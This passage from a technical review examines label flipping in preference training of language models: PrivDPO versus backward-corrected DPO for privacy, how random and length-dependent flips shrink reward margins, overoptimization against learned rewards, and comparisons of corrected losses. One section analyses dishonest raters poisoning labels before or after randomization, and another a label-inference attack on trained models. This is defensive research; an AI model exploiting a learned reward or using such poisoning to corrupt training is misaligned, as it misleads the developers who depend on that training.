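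At ε = 1 and u = 0.5, for example, the new weight is 1.08 with probability 73% and −1.08 with probability 27%, which averages to the original weight of 0.5. Because the method only rescales the loss, it doesn't need to compute a separate gradient for each example, and training takes about as long as ordinary DPO.

The privacy proof compares the two possible true labels. Reversing the label turns v into −v and u into 1 − u. The likely push for the reversed label is then 1 − u + k along −v, which equals u − 1 − k along v, the unlikely push for the original label. Both labels therefore produce the same two pushes, but with the probabilities 1 − f and f swapped, and the ratio of these probabilities is e^ε. If training uses each example only once, its label affects later steps only through this one randomized push, so the guarantee holds for the whole pass.

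Developers usually fine-tune the model on the preferred answers before DPO, which would reveal the labels before they are randomized. Jiang and colleagues instead fine-tune equally on both answers in each pair. The same precaution applies to anyone who flips labels.

### Is PrivDPO different from corrected flipping?

For a single pass, PrivDPO is mathematically the same as randomized response followed by robust DPO, the backward-corrected method from 2024. Robust DPO adds f/(1 − 2f) to every gradient weight. Substituting f = 1/(1 + e^ε) gives

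f/(1 − 2f) = 1/(e^ε − 1) = k.

If the label is not flipped, robust DPO pushes by u + k along v. If the label is flipped, robust DPO pushes by 1 − u + k along −v, which equals u − 1 − k along v. PrivDPO has the same two outcomes, each with the same probability as in robust DPO.

PrivDPO needs the true labels during training, while flipping can take place on the rater's own device. Each further pass of PrivDPO draws new noise and uses another ε of the privacy budget, whereas reusing the stored output of flipping uses no more. Three passes at ε = 1 use a total budget of 3, and averaging the three draws leaves noise with a variance of 0.31 in each corrected label. Flipping once at ε = 3 leaves a variance of only 0.055. Fresh noise does prevent the network from memorizing one particular set of flips, but all the published PrivDPO experiments use a single pass, so they don't test this.

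Flipping labels and then training as usual biases DPO, as Jiang and colleagues argue. Backward correction removes this bias using only the flipped label and the flip probability f, so they are mistaken that removing it requires randomizing the gradient weight, as PrivDPO does. Their paper doesn't test a corrected loss on flipped labels, so its experiments show how much the correction helps but provide little evidence on whether to add noise to the label or the gradient.

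They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on HH-RLHF at ε = 0.5, where f = 0.38. The reward margin is the implicit reward of the human-preferred answer minus that of the other answer, averaged over test pairs.

| Model size | Margin, flipping and usual DPO | Margin, PrivDPO | Accuracy, flipping and usual DPO | Accuracy, PrivDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.040 | 0.154 | 58.6% | 59.4% |
| 7B | 0.085 | 0.383 | 58.9% | 63.2% |
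| 14B | 0.081 | 0.388 | 59.1% | 65.6% |
| 32B | 0.056 | 0.358 | 55.5% | 65.2% |

The margins fit the theory well for small models. Training without correcting for the flips should shrink small gaps to 1 − 2f of their true size, or 0.24 here. Across three models of about 3B parameters and three datasets, this training produced margins 0.22 to 0.28 times as large as PrivDPO's. For the larger models in the table, the ratio falls to between 0.16 and 0.22.

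Accuracy at 3B differs by less than a point, as expected if flips mainly shrink gaps without changing their order. The differences of four to ten points in larger models are harder to explain. Each result comes from one training run, although a few extra runs suggested that accuracy varies by only about one point. All methods used the same untuned settings. When every gap is zero, PrivDPO's gradient is exactly 1/(1 − 2f) times the uncorrected one. With plain gradient descent, this would be equivalent to quadrupling the learning rate. But AdamW, the optimizer used in these experiments, largely cancels such constant factors, so the larger gradient probably isn't the main cause.

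With GPT-4.1 as the judge and ε = 0.5, answers from models trained with PrivDPO also beat those from models trained on flipped labels without correction in 56% to 79% of comparisons, depending on the 3B model and dataset. They won 40% to 50% of comparisons against models trained with ordinary DPO on true labels.

Jiang and colleagues also tested two general-purpose ways of randomizing the gradient weight. Both are unbiased, but they add more noise because they allow for any weight between −1 and 1. One of them, Duchi's mechanism, gave larger margins than uncorrected flipping in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and ε, but uncorrected flipping ordered more test pairs correctly in 11 of them. Removing bias restores the size of the margins, but it can worsen the ordering if it adds too much noise.

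An attack on the finished models supports the privacy claim. The attacker guessed each label from a model's implicit rewards. The researchers then measured how much more accurate the guesses were on training pairs than on test pairs, compared with the same guesses from the original model. This advantage was 7 to 10 percentage points for ordinary DPO and below 1 point for both PrivDPO and flipping at ε = 0.5.

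### Attackers before and after the flip

Where labels are flipped also affects how much damage a dishonest participant can do. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the first answer, the flip probability f is 0.25, and an attacker can change 10% of all labels from the first answer to the second.

If the attacker acts before the flips, the first answer's share falls from 60% to 50%. The correction then undoes the flips on average, so the corrected share is also 50%.

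If the attacker acts after the flips have reduced the share to 55%, the attack lowers it to 45%. The correction turns this into (0.45 − 0.25)/0.5, or 40%, so the wrong answer wins. Backward correction divides every change in the flipped labels by 1 − 2f, including changes that the randomizer didn't make.

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) proves bounds with the same pattern for both reward models and DPO, assuming linear rewards or a similarly simple language model. The attacker can inspect the data before choosing which labels to change. If the comparisons cover all the features well, the attack adds an error proportional to the share of corrupted labels. As in the bounds of Weng and colleagues, more labels don't reduce this error, and an attack after the flips multiplies it by 1/(1 − 2f), or 4.1 at ε = 0.5. With poorer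 coverage, the bounds contain the square root of the corrupted share, again with the extra factor if the attack comes after the flips.

These are upper limits on the harm, so they don't prove that the later attack is always worse. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the full factor is unavoidable with good coverage, because it is unavoidable when estimating a simple average. They suspect the square root of the factor may be enough with poorer coverage.

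They also trained GPT2-large, a small language model, with robust DPO on 1,697 artificial preferences between risky and cautious financial advice. They corrupted 10% of the labels and measured how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's.

| Privacy budget ε | Win rate, corruption before flipping | Win rate, corruption after flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6% | 65.4% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 58.6% |

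Only the difference at ε = 0.5 is clearly larger than the variation between the five runs. The corruption was also milder than in the theory, because it reversed a random tenth of the labels. Even so, the order of corruption and flipping changes how many labels end up wrong. At ε = 0.5, 40% of labels are wrong if corruption comes first and 44% if it comes second, because a later flip can undo an earlier corruption.

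This creates a conflict with local privacy. If the randomizer runs on a rater's own device, a dishonest rater can bypass it and send whichever label does the most damage (the attack after flipping). If the platform flips the labels on its own server, that rater can only attack before flipping, but the platform sees everyone's true choices. Stronger privacy makes the conflict worse, because each label that bypasses the randomizer counts 1/(1 − 2f) times as much as an honest rater's label does on average.

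## Experiments with usual training on flipped labels

Reward models trained on flipped labels with the ordinary logistic loss usually lose only a few percentage points of accuracy until about 30% of the labels are wrong, but their reward margins shrink at much lower flip rates. Both results roughly agree with the theory for random flips. A small loss of accuracy can still come with a large loss on other measures. In one test, flipping 20% of the labels removed about half of the gain from preference training. Flips that follow a pattern, such as favoring shorter answers, can do far more harm than random flips at the same rate.

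### Accuracy and margins

*Aligning to Illusions*, the 2026 paper with the experiment on easy and hard pairs, also tests plain random flips. Wu flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels in HH-RLHF, trained reward models for one pass with the logistic loss, and tested the models on pairs with their original labels. At each flip rate, Wu trained DeBERTa five times and the larger Gemma-2-2B three times.

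DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20%, 4.5 points with 30% and 17.4 points with 50%. At 50%, the labels carry no information and DeBERTa does no better than chance, so its accuracy without added flips was about 67%.

The average reward margin fell much faster than accuracy. Wu fitted a curve to the margins and estimated that they halve at a flip rate of 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy was still above 61% at a flip rate of 30%.

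Theory predicts this combination, because random flips move every win probability towards one half without crossing it. For a single pair, the formula for the shrunken gap puts the halfway point at

f = σ(Δ/2)σ(−Δ/2),

where Δ is the gap learned without flips. This is 25% for a very small gap, 20% for a gap of 2 and 15% for a gap of 3.

Neither model matches the formula exactly. DeBERTa's 16% would fit a typical gap of about 2.7, which seems large for a model that misorders a third of the test pairs. DeBERTa probably also learned less from noisier labels, which would shrink the margins further. Gemma's 33% is above the formula's maximum of 25%. The formula assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss, but one pass may be too short for the gaps to reach full size on clean labels, so flips would appear to shrink them less. Wu tested no flip rates between 30% and 50%, so Gemma's halfway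 point is uncertain.

The models became less confident as more training labels were flipped. The share of test pairs that they ordered correctly with high confidence fell from 39% with no flipped labels to almost zero when half were flipped, while confident errors did not become more common.

A small change in accuracy can also hide many changes in individual pairs. With 10% of labels flipped, the model ordered 11% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would occur between any two training runs. A McNemar test, which uses only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, distinguished models trained with 10% flips from those trained on the original labels in 64% of comparisons, and in every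 comparison at 20% flips and above. However, the test requires a model trained on the original labels, which a developer who has only flipped labels can't train.

Wu also measured the correlation between reward and answer length, which was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% flips. At 50% flips, Wu reports a correlation of 0.39 and concludes that a model trained on pure noise orders answers by length. But 0.39 is a rank correlation, while 0.16 is a Pearson correlation. The Pearson correlation at 50% was 0.15, so the comparison doesn't show that the dependence on length more than doubled. A rank correlation of 0.39 is still a clear tendency to prefer longer answers, though it leaves most of the ordering unexplained. Random labels can't teach this tendency, so it presumably comes from the pretrained network, whose internal representation of an answer partly reflects its length.

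### Other datasets and models

Two years earlier, in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) had also found that accuracy stayed fairly stable while confidence fell. They trained reward models from four language models on four preference datasets. The table shows how much of its best test accuracy each reward model kept with 30% of the labels flipped.

| Dataset | OPT, 350M parameters | TinyLlama, 1B | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2 Chat, 7B |
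|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS Arena | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues describe the datasets as extremely noise invariant, with performance unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped. They report the share of its original accuracy that a model keeps, which makes losses look small because random guessing gets 50% of pairs right. A model that falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 78.9%, as Llama 2 did on HH-RLHF, would take a model from 70% to 55%. In Wu's later experiment, DeBERTa kept about 93% of its accuracy on the same dataset at the same flip rate, which supports the claim that losses are moderate but not that there are none.

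Wu suggests that larger models may cope better with flipped labels, because Gemma's margins shrank less than DeBERTa's, though the two models also differ in architecture. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, however, the base version of Llama 2 lost more accuracy than the much smaller TinyLlama on all four datasets.

Shen and colleagues also found that as they flipped more labels, the probabilities that the models gave to the preferred answers gathered around 0.5. On UltraFeedback, the calibration error fell from 0.183 without flips to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped. The likely reason is that the original model was overconfident on new data, and the flips offset this by shrinking the gaps between its scores. With a perfectly fitted model, flips would instead worsen calibration by making the model understate how often the better answer wins. A model that gives every answer a 50% chance would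 have no calibration error in this test, but it couldn't tell better answers from worse ones.

### Why the damage accelerates

Language models trained on flipped preferences also lose less performance from the first flips than from later ones. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO to summarize Reddit posts and to answer as a helpful assistant. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the correct labels, and the researchers corrupted up to 50% of them. They measured how often the reward model preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

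Each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still improved the model at 45% noise, but made it worse when the labels were completely random.

A simple calculation gives the same shape. Suppose that with clean labels the estimated gap between two fairly close answers is four standard errors from zero. Flipping a fraction f of the labels multiplies the gap by about 1 − 2f and leaves the standard error nearly unchanged. The chance that the estimate has the right sign is then 99.9% at f = 0.1, 99% at 0.2, 94% at 0.3, 79% at 0.4 and 50% at 0.5. The chance falls slowly while the gap is still several standard errors from zero, then faster as the gap shrinks. With less data, the gap starts fewer standard errors from zero, so the decline should start at a smaller f.

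Wu's accuracy figures follow this curve, as do the overall scores of the eight-billion-parameter Llama model that Afsharrad and colleagues trained on partly randomized seven-level labels. The Llama scores are only indirect evidence about usual training, because the loss was a likelihood for graded labels rather than the usual logistic loss.

| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench average | RM-Bench average |
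|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Both averages drop most sharply in the last step, when no informative labels remain. Afsharrad and colleagues say that replacing a quarter of the labels leaves performance at the clean level. This is true for RM-Bench but not obviously for RewardBench, where the average fell by 3.9 points. That fall could be chance, because the RewardBench average varied between 80.8% and 84.6% in the runs that only moved labels by one level.

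Even a slow initial decline can remove much of the benefit of training. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained Mistral-7B with SimPO, a relative of DPO that scores an answer by its average log probability per token. The starting model had a length-adjusted win rate of 17.1% on a standard instruction-following test. Training on the original labels raised this to 32.1%, but training with 20% of the labels flipped raised it to only 25.1%. Three further runs on the original labels scored between 30.4% and 33.0%, so ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain the difference. The 7-point loss at 20% noise is within the range that Gao and colleagues found, but it is almost half of the improvement from training on the original labels.

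Stronger regularization did not prevent such losses in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A larger drift penalty generally failed to help and sometimes hurt. More dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training, made the results significantly worse.

### Random and length-dependent flips

Gao and colleagues compared random flips with errors that become more common as the two answers get closer in quality, and with errors from adding random noise to each answer's reward. At the same overall noise rate, the results did not differ significantly, so they concluded that the rate of noise matters but not its type. However, none of these errors systematically favor a particular kind of answer.

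Cho and colleagues trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on Anthropic's HH data with labels flipped either at random or in a way that made shorter answers look better. The table shows the accuracy of the implicit reward after ordinary DPO training.

| Flip rate | Random flips | Length-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
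| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of the labels in a length-dependent way lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, almost twice the drop from flipping 40% at random. Accuracy doesn't fall steadily in either column, so differences of one or two points probably mean little, but the difference between the columns is far larger.

The two kinds of flips differ in how they change the evidence about length. Suppose the longer answer wins 55% of the comparisons. Random flips at f = 0.1 lower this to 54%. Reversing the same number of labels, but only where the longer answer won, lowers it to 45%, so shorter answers now win more often. Random flips weaken the evidence about length, tone or any other feature but never reverse its direction, because the formula for the observed probability q also holds for averages over many pairs.

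Deliberately flipping labels at random is therefore much safer than the flip rate alone suggests, provided that the flips don't depend on the text. A software error that flipped labels more often for long answers could do a lot of damage even at a flip rate that would otherwise be harmless. Correcting for the average flip rate would not remove the resulting bias.

### Flips that imitate human raters

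Some researchers flip labels to reproduce overoptimization, a problem that occurs with human feedback. A language model trained to maximize a learned reward at first gets better by human standards. If training continues, the learned reward keeps rising but the answers can get worse, because the language model has found answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Dubois and colleagues wanted AlpacaFarm's simulated raters to produce this effect. They built 13 raters from different language models and prompts, and flipped 25% of the choices. They then trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons and optimized a seven-billion-parameter language model against them. With human labels, the win rate rose and then fell as the learned reward increased. AlpacaFarm's labels gave the same pattern, but unflipped labels from a single GPT-4 prompt did not.

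Dubois and colleagues found that overoptimization was strongest when they combined flipped labels with a variety of raters, and say it also seems to occur with flips alone. But the combination made the simulated raters less consistent than real ones. A new label disagreed with the majority of three others 35% of the time for people, 26% for the 13 simulated raters without flips, and 43% with flips. A lower flip probability would have brought the simulated rate closer to the human one.

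Human judges also compared the resulting models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The starting model won 44% of these comparisons. After reinforcement learning, it won 43% with AlpacaFarm's labels, 50% with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, and 55% with human labels. The flips may explain part of the lower win rate with AlpacaFarm's labels, since they cut the information in labels on close pairs to about a quarter. But the single prompt also had different preferences from the 13 raters, and it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

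Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, isolated the effect of the flips more cleanly. They used a seven-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, either unchanged or with 25% flipped, and used the large model to measure the true quality of the final answers. Two raters who each make random errors 25% of the time agree on 62.5% of pairs, which is near the bottom of the 60–75% agreement range that the paper gives for people.

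Overoptimization occurred even without flips, as it had in the earlier work that Coste and colleagues extended. AlpacaFarm's result with GPT-4 therefore doesn't mean that consistent labels prevent overoptimization. AlpacaFarm used much larger reward models than most of those in this experiment and chose among at most 1,024 answers per prompt, while Coste and colleagues chose among up to 12,500. Overoptimization might have appeared there too with more optimization.

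Flipped labels made overoptimization harder to prevent. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models with different random seeds and combined their scores. When picking the best of many answers, averaging the scores prevented overoptimization without flips but not with 25% of the labels flipped. Taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the models still worked. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved the final quality by about 30% without flips and up to 75% with them, although the larger percentage may partly reflect a lower starting point.

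In reinforcement learning with flipped labels, a single reward model needed a drift penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and a penalty that large noticeably reduced quality. With the lowest of the five models' scores or the disagreement penalty, a drift penalty of 0.01 was enough. The five models also disagreed much more from the start when trained on flipped labels. Because they all trained on the same flips, combining them can remove only the errors that differ between runs, not those that all five learned from the same wrong label.

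Smaller gaps between scores can't explain these results by themselves, because picking the highest-scoring answer depends only on the order of the scores. The flips affect which answer is picked through random errors in the scores. At f = 0.25, usual training halves the real differences between close answers but leaves the random errors about as large, so the errors are twice as large relative to the differences. Picking the highest of many scores favors answers whose errors happen to be positive.

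For example, suppose that true quality and error are both normally distributed, with equal spread when the labels are clean. The selected answer then gives 71% of the improvement that a perfect reward model would give. If the relative error doubles, this falls to 45%. In this simple model, quality improves more slowly but never declines. Quality would decline only if the errors were worst among the highest-scoring answers, such as when an answer unlike anything in the training data gets a very high reward.

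In Wu's experiment, the gain from picking the best answer disappeared as more labels were flipped. For each of 200 prompts, a reward model picked the best of up to 64 answers, and a model trained on the original labels scored the choice. The improvement over a random answer was 0.335 reward points without flips and almost zero with 50% flips. The learned reward of the chosen answer rose with the number of answers even when the reward model was trained on pure noise. This rise, which Wu calls an illusion of optimization, is simple arithmetic. The highest of 64 numbers is on average higher than the highest of 8, even when the numbers are random, so a rising learned reward is not evidence that the answers are improving.

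### Errors in the original labels

Preference labels collected from people are noisy even with 0% added flips. The researchers who built HH-RLHF agreed with its raters on only about 63% of pairs, and the 50 participants in another part of Wu's study agreed with the existing labels 56% of the time. Wu infers an original noise rate of 10% to 15%. If all the disagreement between researchers and raters came from independent errors at the same rate, that rate would be about 24%. But much of the disagreement probably reflects real differences of opinion about close pairs, so the rate of mistakes is hard to know.

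These errors affect the test labels as well as the training labels. If a share e of the test labels are wrong at random, a model that is really right on a share a of the pairs gets a measured accuracy of

e + (1 − 2e)a.

With e = 0.24, DeBERTa's measured 67% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 83%, and the 4.5-point loss at 30% flips would correspond to a true loss of almost 9 points. This is an extreme case, but errors of this kind always make the damage from flips look smaller than it is. Gao et al. and Coste et al. avoided the problem by using a large reward model to define the true preferences, so their results depend on how closely that model resembles human judgment.

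A developer who flips labels for privacy has the same problem, but worse, because the held-out labels are flipped too. Since f is known, the developer can recover the real accuracy with Warner's estimator, though the result is noisier. The corrected accuracy still depends only on which answer in each pair scores higher, so it would stay the same if every gap between scores shrank to a tenth of its size.

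## Experiments comparing corrected losses

Correcting the loss usually improves neural networks trained on flipped labels, but the improvement varies widely between studies. Backward correction has helped DPO in most tests with random flips, including tests by researchers proposing other methods. Its gains for separate reward models are smaller and less consistent. Forward correction did better than backward correction in one detailed set of reward-model experiments and worse in another. Most of these studies report win rates, which don't reliably show whether a correction restores the reward gaps.

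### Movie reviews and dialogue

Chowdhury and colleagues introduced robust DPO in 2024 and tested it on movie reviews. GPT2-large continued reviews from their first 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was higher for more positive reviews. The researchers took 10,000 pairs with a clear difference in reward, flipped labels at a rate of f = 0.4, and trained on the result. They also trained a separate reward model with the same losses, then used it to train the language model with reinforcement learning. The table gives the average reward of the final reviews.

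| Method | Clean labels, usual training | Flipped labels, usual training | Flipped labels, smoothing | Flipped labels, backward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Separate reward model | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The DPO results are in the order theory predicts. At f = 0.4, the ceiling on a directly fitted gap is 0.41 with usual training and only 0.08 with smoothing, so both methods should keep the language model close to its starting point. Backward correction has no such ceiling. A weaker drift penalty might have helped usual DPO in the same way, but Chowdhury and colleagues don't report trying one.

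Smoothing beat usual training for the separate reward model, but theory doesn't explain why, since smoothing shrinks the gaps further. Smoothing may have kept the reward model from memorizing flips, or the difference may be due to chance. The paper reports no repeated runs, and usual DPO scored 0.93 after 200 training steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 600. The task is also unusually easy, because a model only has to learn that positive reviews are better and has thousands of labels to learn it from.

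Chowdhury and colleagues then trained on the HH dialogue data without adding flips. They tried assumed flip rates from 0.1 to 0.4 for robust DPO and chose 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on a subset of the test data. They compared the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. For Llama-2-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge, robust DPO improved the starting model's win rate by 51%, usual DPO by 46% and smoothing by 39%. The order was the same for GPT2-large, with improvements of 24%, 22% and 18%. These results suggest that the correction can also help with errors already in the data, but the comparison favors robust DPO a little, because smoothing used the rate that worked best for robust DPO.

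### Reward models that pick the best of 20 answers

In 2026, Wang and colleagues compared both corrections on HH dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts. They trained reward models from Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B for three passes over the data, with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped in addition to any existing errors. For each of 1,000 test prompts, a language model wrote 20 answers and the reward model picked one. GPT-5 judged whether the chosen answer was better than the language model's default answer.

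Llama's win rate, averaged over both tasks and all three flip rates, was 75.5% with usual training, 75.7% with smoothing, 75.7% with backward correction and 79.4% with forward correction. The results varied a lot across these settings. The next table shows how many percentage points each correction added to the win rate of usual training.

| Model and task | Backward, 0% added flips | Backward, 20% | Backward, 40% | Forward, 0% | Forward, 20% | Forward, 40% |
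|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, dialogue | −0.1 | 0.0 | +2.7 | +1.4 | +0.6 | +2.9 |
| Llama, summaries | −2.1 | +1.3 | −0.5 | +3.4 | +6.8 | +8.4 |
| Qwen, dialogue | +2.3 | +7.0 | +8.2 | +4.2 | +6.3 | +14.3 |
| Qwen, summaries | −4.5 | −2.6 | +1.4 | +0.2 | +3.8 | +8.3 |
| Average | −1.1 | +1.4 | +3.0 | +2.3 | +4.4 | +8.5 |

Backward correction clearly helped only Qwen on dialogue, where it raised the win rate from 43.9% to 52.1% with 40% of labels flipped. With 1,000 prompts, differences of less than about four points could be due to chance, even before counting variation between training runs. Most of the other differences for backward correction are that small.

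On average, both corrections still help more as the number of flips rises, as they should if they are correcting for the flips. Forward correction beats backward correction by 5.5 points with 40% added flips and by 3.4 points with no added flips, so a good part of its advantage does not come from the deliberate flips.

The Llama averages do not show that backward correction falls short of its theoretical guarantees, because picking the best of 20 answers tests how the reward model orders them, not the size of the gaps between their scores. Forward correction may improve the order by giving implausible labels little influence, which makes flipped labels less harmful over three passes through the data.

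Wang and colleagues also used their reward models in reinforcement learning with GRPO, a method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. For Qwen on dialogue with 40% added label flips, the final language model's win rate was 48.5% with usual reward training and 56.5% with forward correction. This comparison probably doesn't test the size of reward gaps, because the researchers sampled only two answers per prompt, and standard GRPO divides each reward's difference from the average by the rewards' standard deviation. With two answers, the better one gets the same score whether its reward is higher by 0.1 or by 10.

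### The same losses in DPO

In the DPO experiments by Wang and colleagues, backward correction did almost as well as forward correction. These are average win rates over both tasks and all three flip rates:

| Model and method | Usual training | Smoothing | Backward correction | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, reward model | 75.5% | 75.7% | 75.7% | 79.4% |
| Llama, DPO | 71.4% | 70.7% | 84.7% | 85.9% |
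| Qwen, reward model | 63.9% | 65.0% | 65.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen, DPO | 65.9% | 63.6% | 74.5% | 79.4% |

The larger gains make sense because shrunken gaps directly weaken DPO's training. But the flips can't account for all of the improvement. For Llama on summaries with no added flips, usual DPO won 72.2% of comparisons and backward correction won 85.9%. Uncorrected IPO, which uses a squared loss, won 86.5%. Correcting for a high assumed flip rate enlarges the gaps, much as weakening the drift penalty would. All the DPO runs on a task used the same penalty strength, so some of the benefit could come from letting the language model move further from its starting point.

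The drop in win rate as flips increase is a cleaner measure of how well a loss tolerates flips, because it excludes any advantage the loss has without added flips. Going from 0% to 40% added flips lowered the win rate by an average of 17 points for usual DPO, 9 for backward correction and 9.5 for forward correction across the two models and two tasks. By this measure, the two corrections tolerate flips about equally well in DPO, and each prevents almost half of the drop.

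A more recent experiment is closer to deliberate flipping because its losses used the true flip rate. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated ratings. They flipped labels at random and ran each setting three times. A large reward model compared each method's answers with those of DPO trained on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means that the method did as well as DPO without added flips.

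| Flip probability f | Usual DPO | Smoothing | Backward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% |
| 0.2 | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% |
| 0.3 | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% |

Backward correction recovered most of the performance lost to label flipping at a flip rate of f = 0.1, but only about a third of it at f = 0.3. This is expected of a method that removes bias but leaves the extra noise. Smoothing did worse than no correction at every flip rate, by more than the usual variation between runs.

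Backward correction showed an advantage only on the second pass through the data. After one pass, the win rates of standard DPO, smoothing and backward correction were within about one point of each other. Early in training, the gradients of the three losses differ mainly by a constant factor, which common optimizers largely cancel, as with PrivDPO.

### Larger models

Wang and colleagues trained larger reward models on UltraFeedback without adding flips. With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate was 68.9% for standard training, 63.6% for backward correction and 72.5% for forward correction. With Qwen-3-8B, the figures were 54.3%, 63.9% and 64.6%. Backward correction lowered the win rate by about 5 points for Llama and raised it by about 10 for Qwen. Errors in the data can't explain this difference, because both models learned from the same labels.

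DPO gave steadier results on this dataset. Backward correction raised the win rate from 65.4% to 72.1% for the Llama model and from 56.3% to 58.3% for the Qwen model, while forward correction raised it to 74.3% and 60.6%, respectively. Forward correction also raised the win rate of the largest model tested, Qwen-3-14B, from 65.7% to 73.0%. The researchers did not report a backward correction result for that model.

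### Flips that depend on the answers

Correcting the loss with a single flip rate should work less well when some labels are more likely to flip than others. Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen reward models on dialogue by flipping labels more often when the two answers had similar rewards. At an average flip rate of 40%, backward correction improved the win rate by only 2.2 points, compared with 8.2 points when labels were flipped at random. Forward correction still improved it by 8.6 points.

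In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) reversed labels according to properties of the pair, such as the length of the answers. They compared standard DPO, robust DPO (a backward correction), and their own method, a forward correction that learns a separate flip rate for each pair. For Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback with 20% of labels reversed, backward correction raised accuracy from 58.6% to 61.7% but lowered the win rate from 56.4% to 54.9%. On a version of HH in which the preferred answers are easy to recognize, with 30% reversed, it hardly changed accuracy but raised the win rate from 21% to 58%. The learned forward correction kept accuracy near 70% on UltraFeedback even with 40% reversed. This test favored the method, because answer length partly determined which labels the researchers reversed, and the method used answer length to predict the reversals.

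Pan and colleagues' experiments with CleanRM, their method for labels of single answers, provide the most direct comparison of the two corrections. They used a separate model's predictions to set how likely each label was to flip. They compared CleanRM with 20 other ways of handling noisy labels on three datasets, and it explained the most variation in the clean test labels on all three. They also replaced parts of CleanRM one at a time. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average label.

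| Loss | Assumed flip rates | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | None | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Backward correction | One rate for all labels | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Forward correction | Estimated for each answer | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Backward correction (CleanRM) | Estimated for each answer | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The last two rows use the same method to estimate flip rates, and backward correction outperforms forward correction on every dataset. Pan and colleagues say this is because forward correction biases the model. That can't be the whole explanation, since both corrections target the same rewards when the rates are right and the model is flexible. But the estimated rates contain errors, which may affect the two losses differently.

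Several other methods had a lower average absolute error than CleanRM on each dataset, but CleanRM's advantage in R² over usual training held for language models of up to 70 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning with CleanRM's rewards, Qwen3-8B gave safe responses to 79% of a set of adversarial prompts, compared with 67% using a reward model trained in the usual way and 75% using the strongest alternative tested. Pan and colleagues did not include the forward-corrected version in this reinforcement learning test.

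### Why the results disagree

All five groups report that their own method is the best, or level with the best, on their main measure. The results may still be right, but researchers tend to notice and fix problems in their own method more readily than in a competitor's, so comparisons between methods they did not invent are especially useful. Wang and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both found that backward correction improved DPO under random flips, although both were arguing for other methods. There seems to be no similarly independent comparison of backward and forward correction in neural networks. Forward correction did better in a comparison by the group that had proposed it, and backward correction did better in one by a group that had built its method around backward correction.

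The two corrections were also never tested at the same assumed flip rate, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the rate. Wang and colleagues treated the rate as unknown and searched for the best setting for each loss. They tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for backward correction, but their settings for forward correction correspond to about 0.29, 0.38 and 0.44. The difference could matter a lot when 20% of the labels are deliberately flipped. If a tenth of the original labels were already wrong at random, the combined rate would be 26%, which is close to the lowest forward setting but falls between two backward ones.

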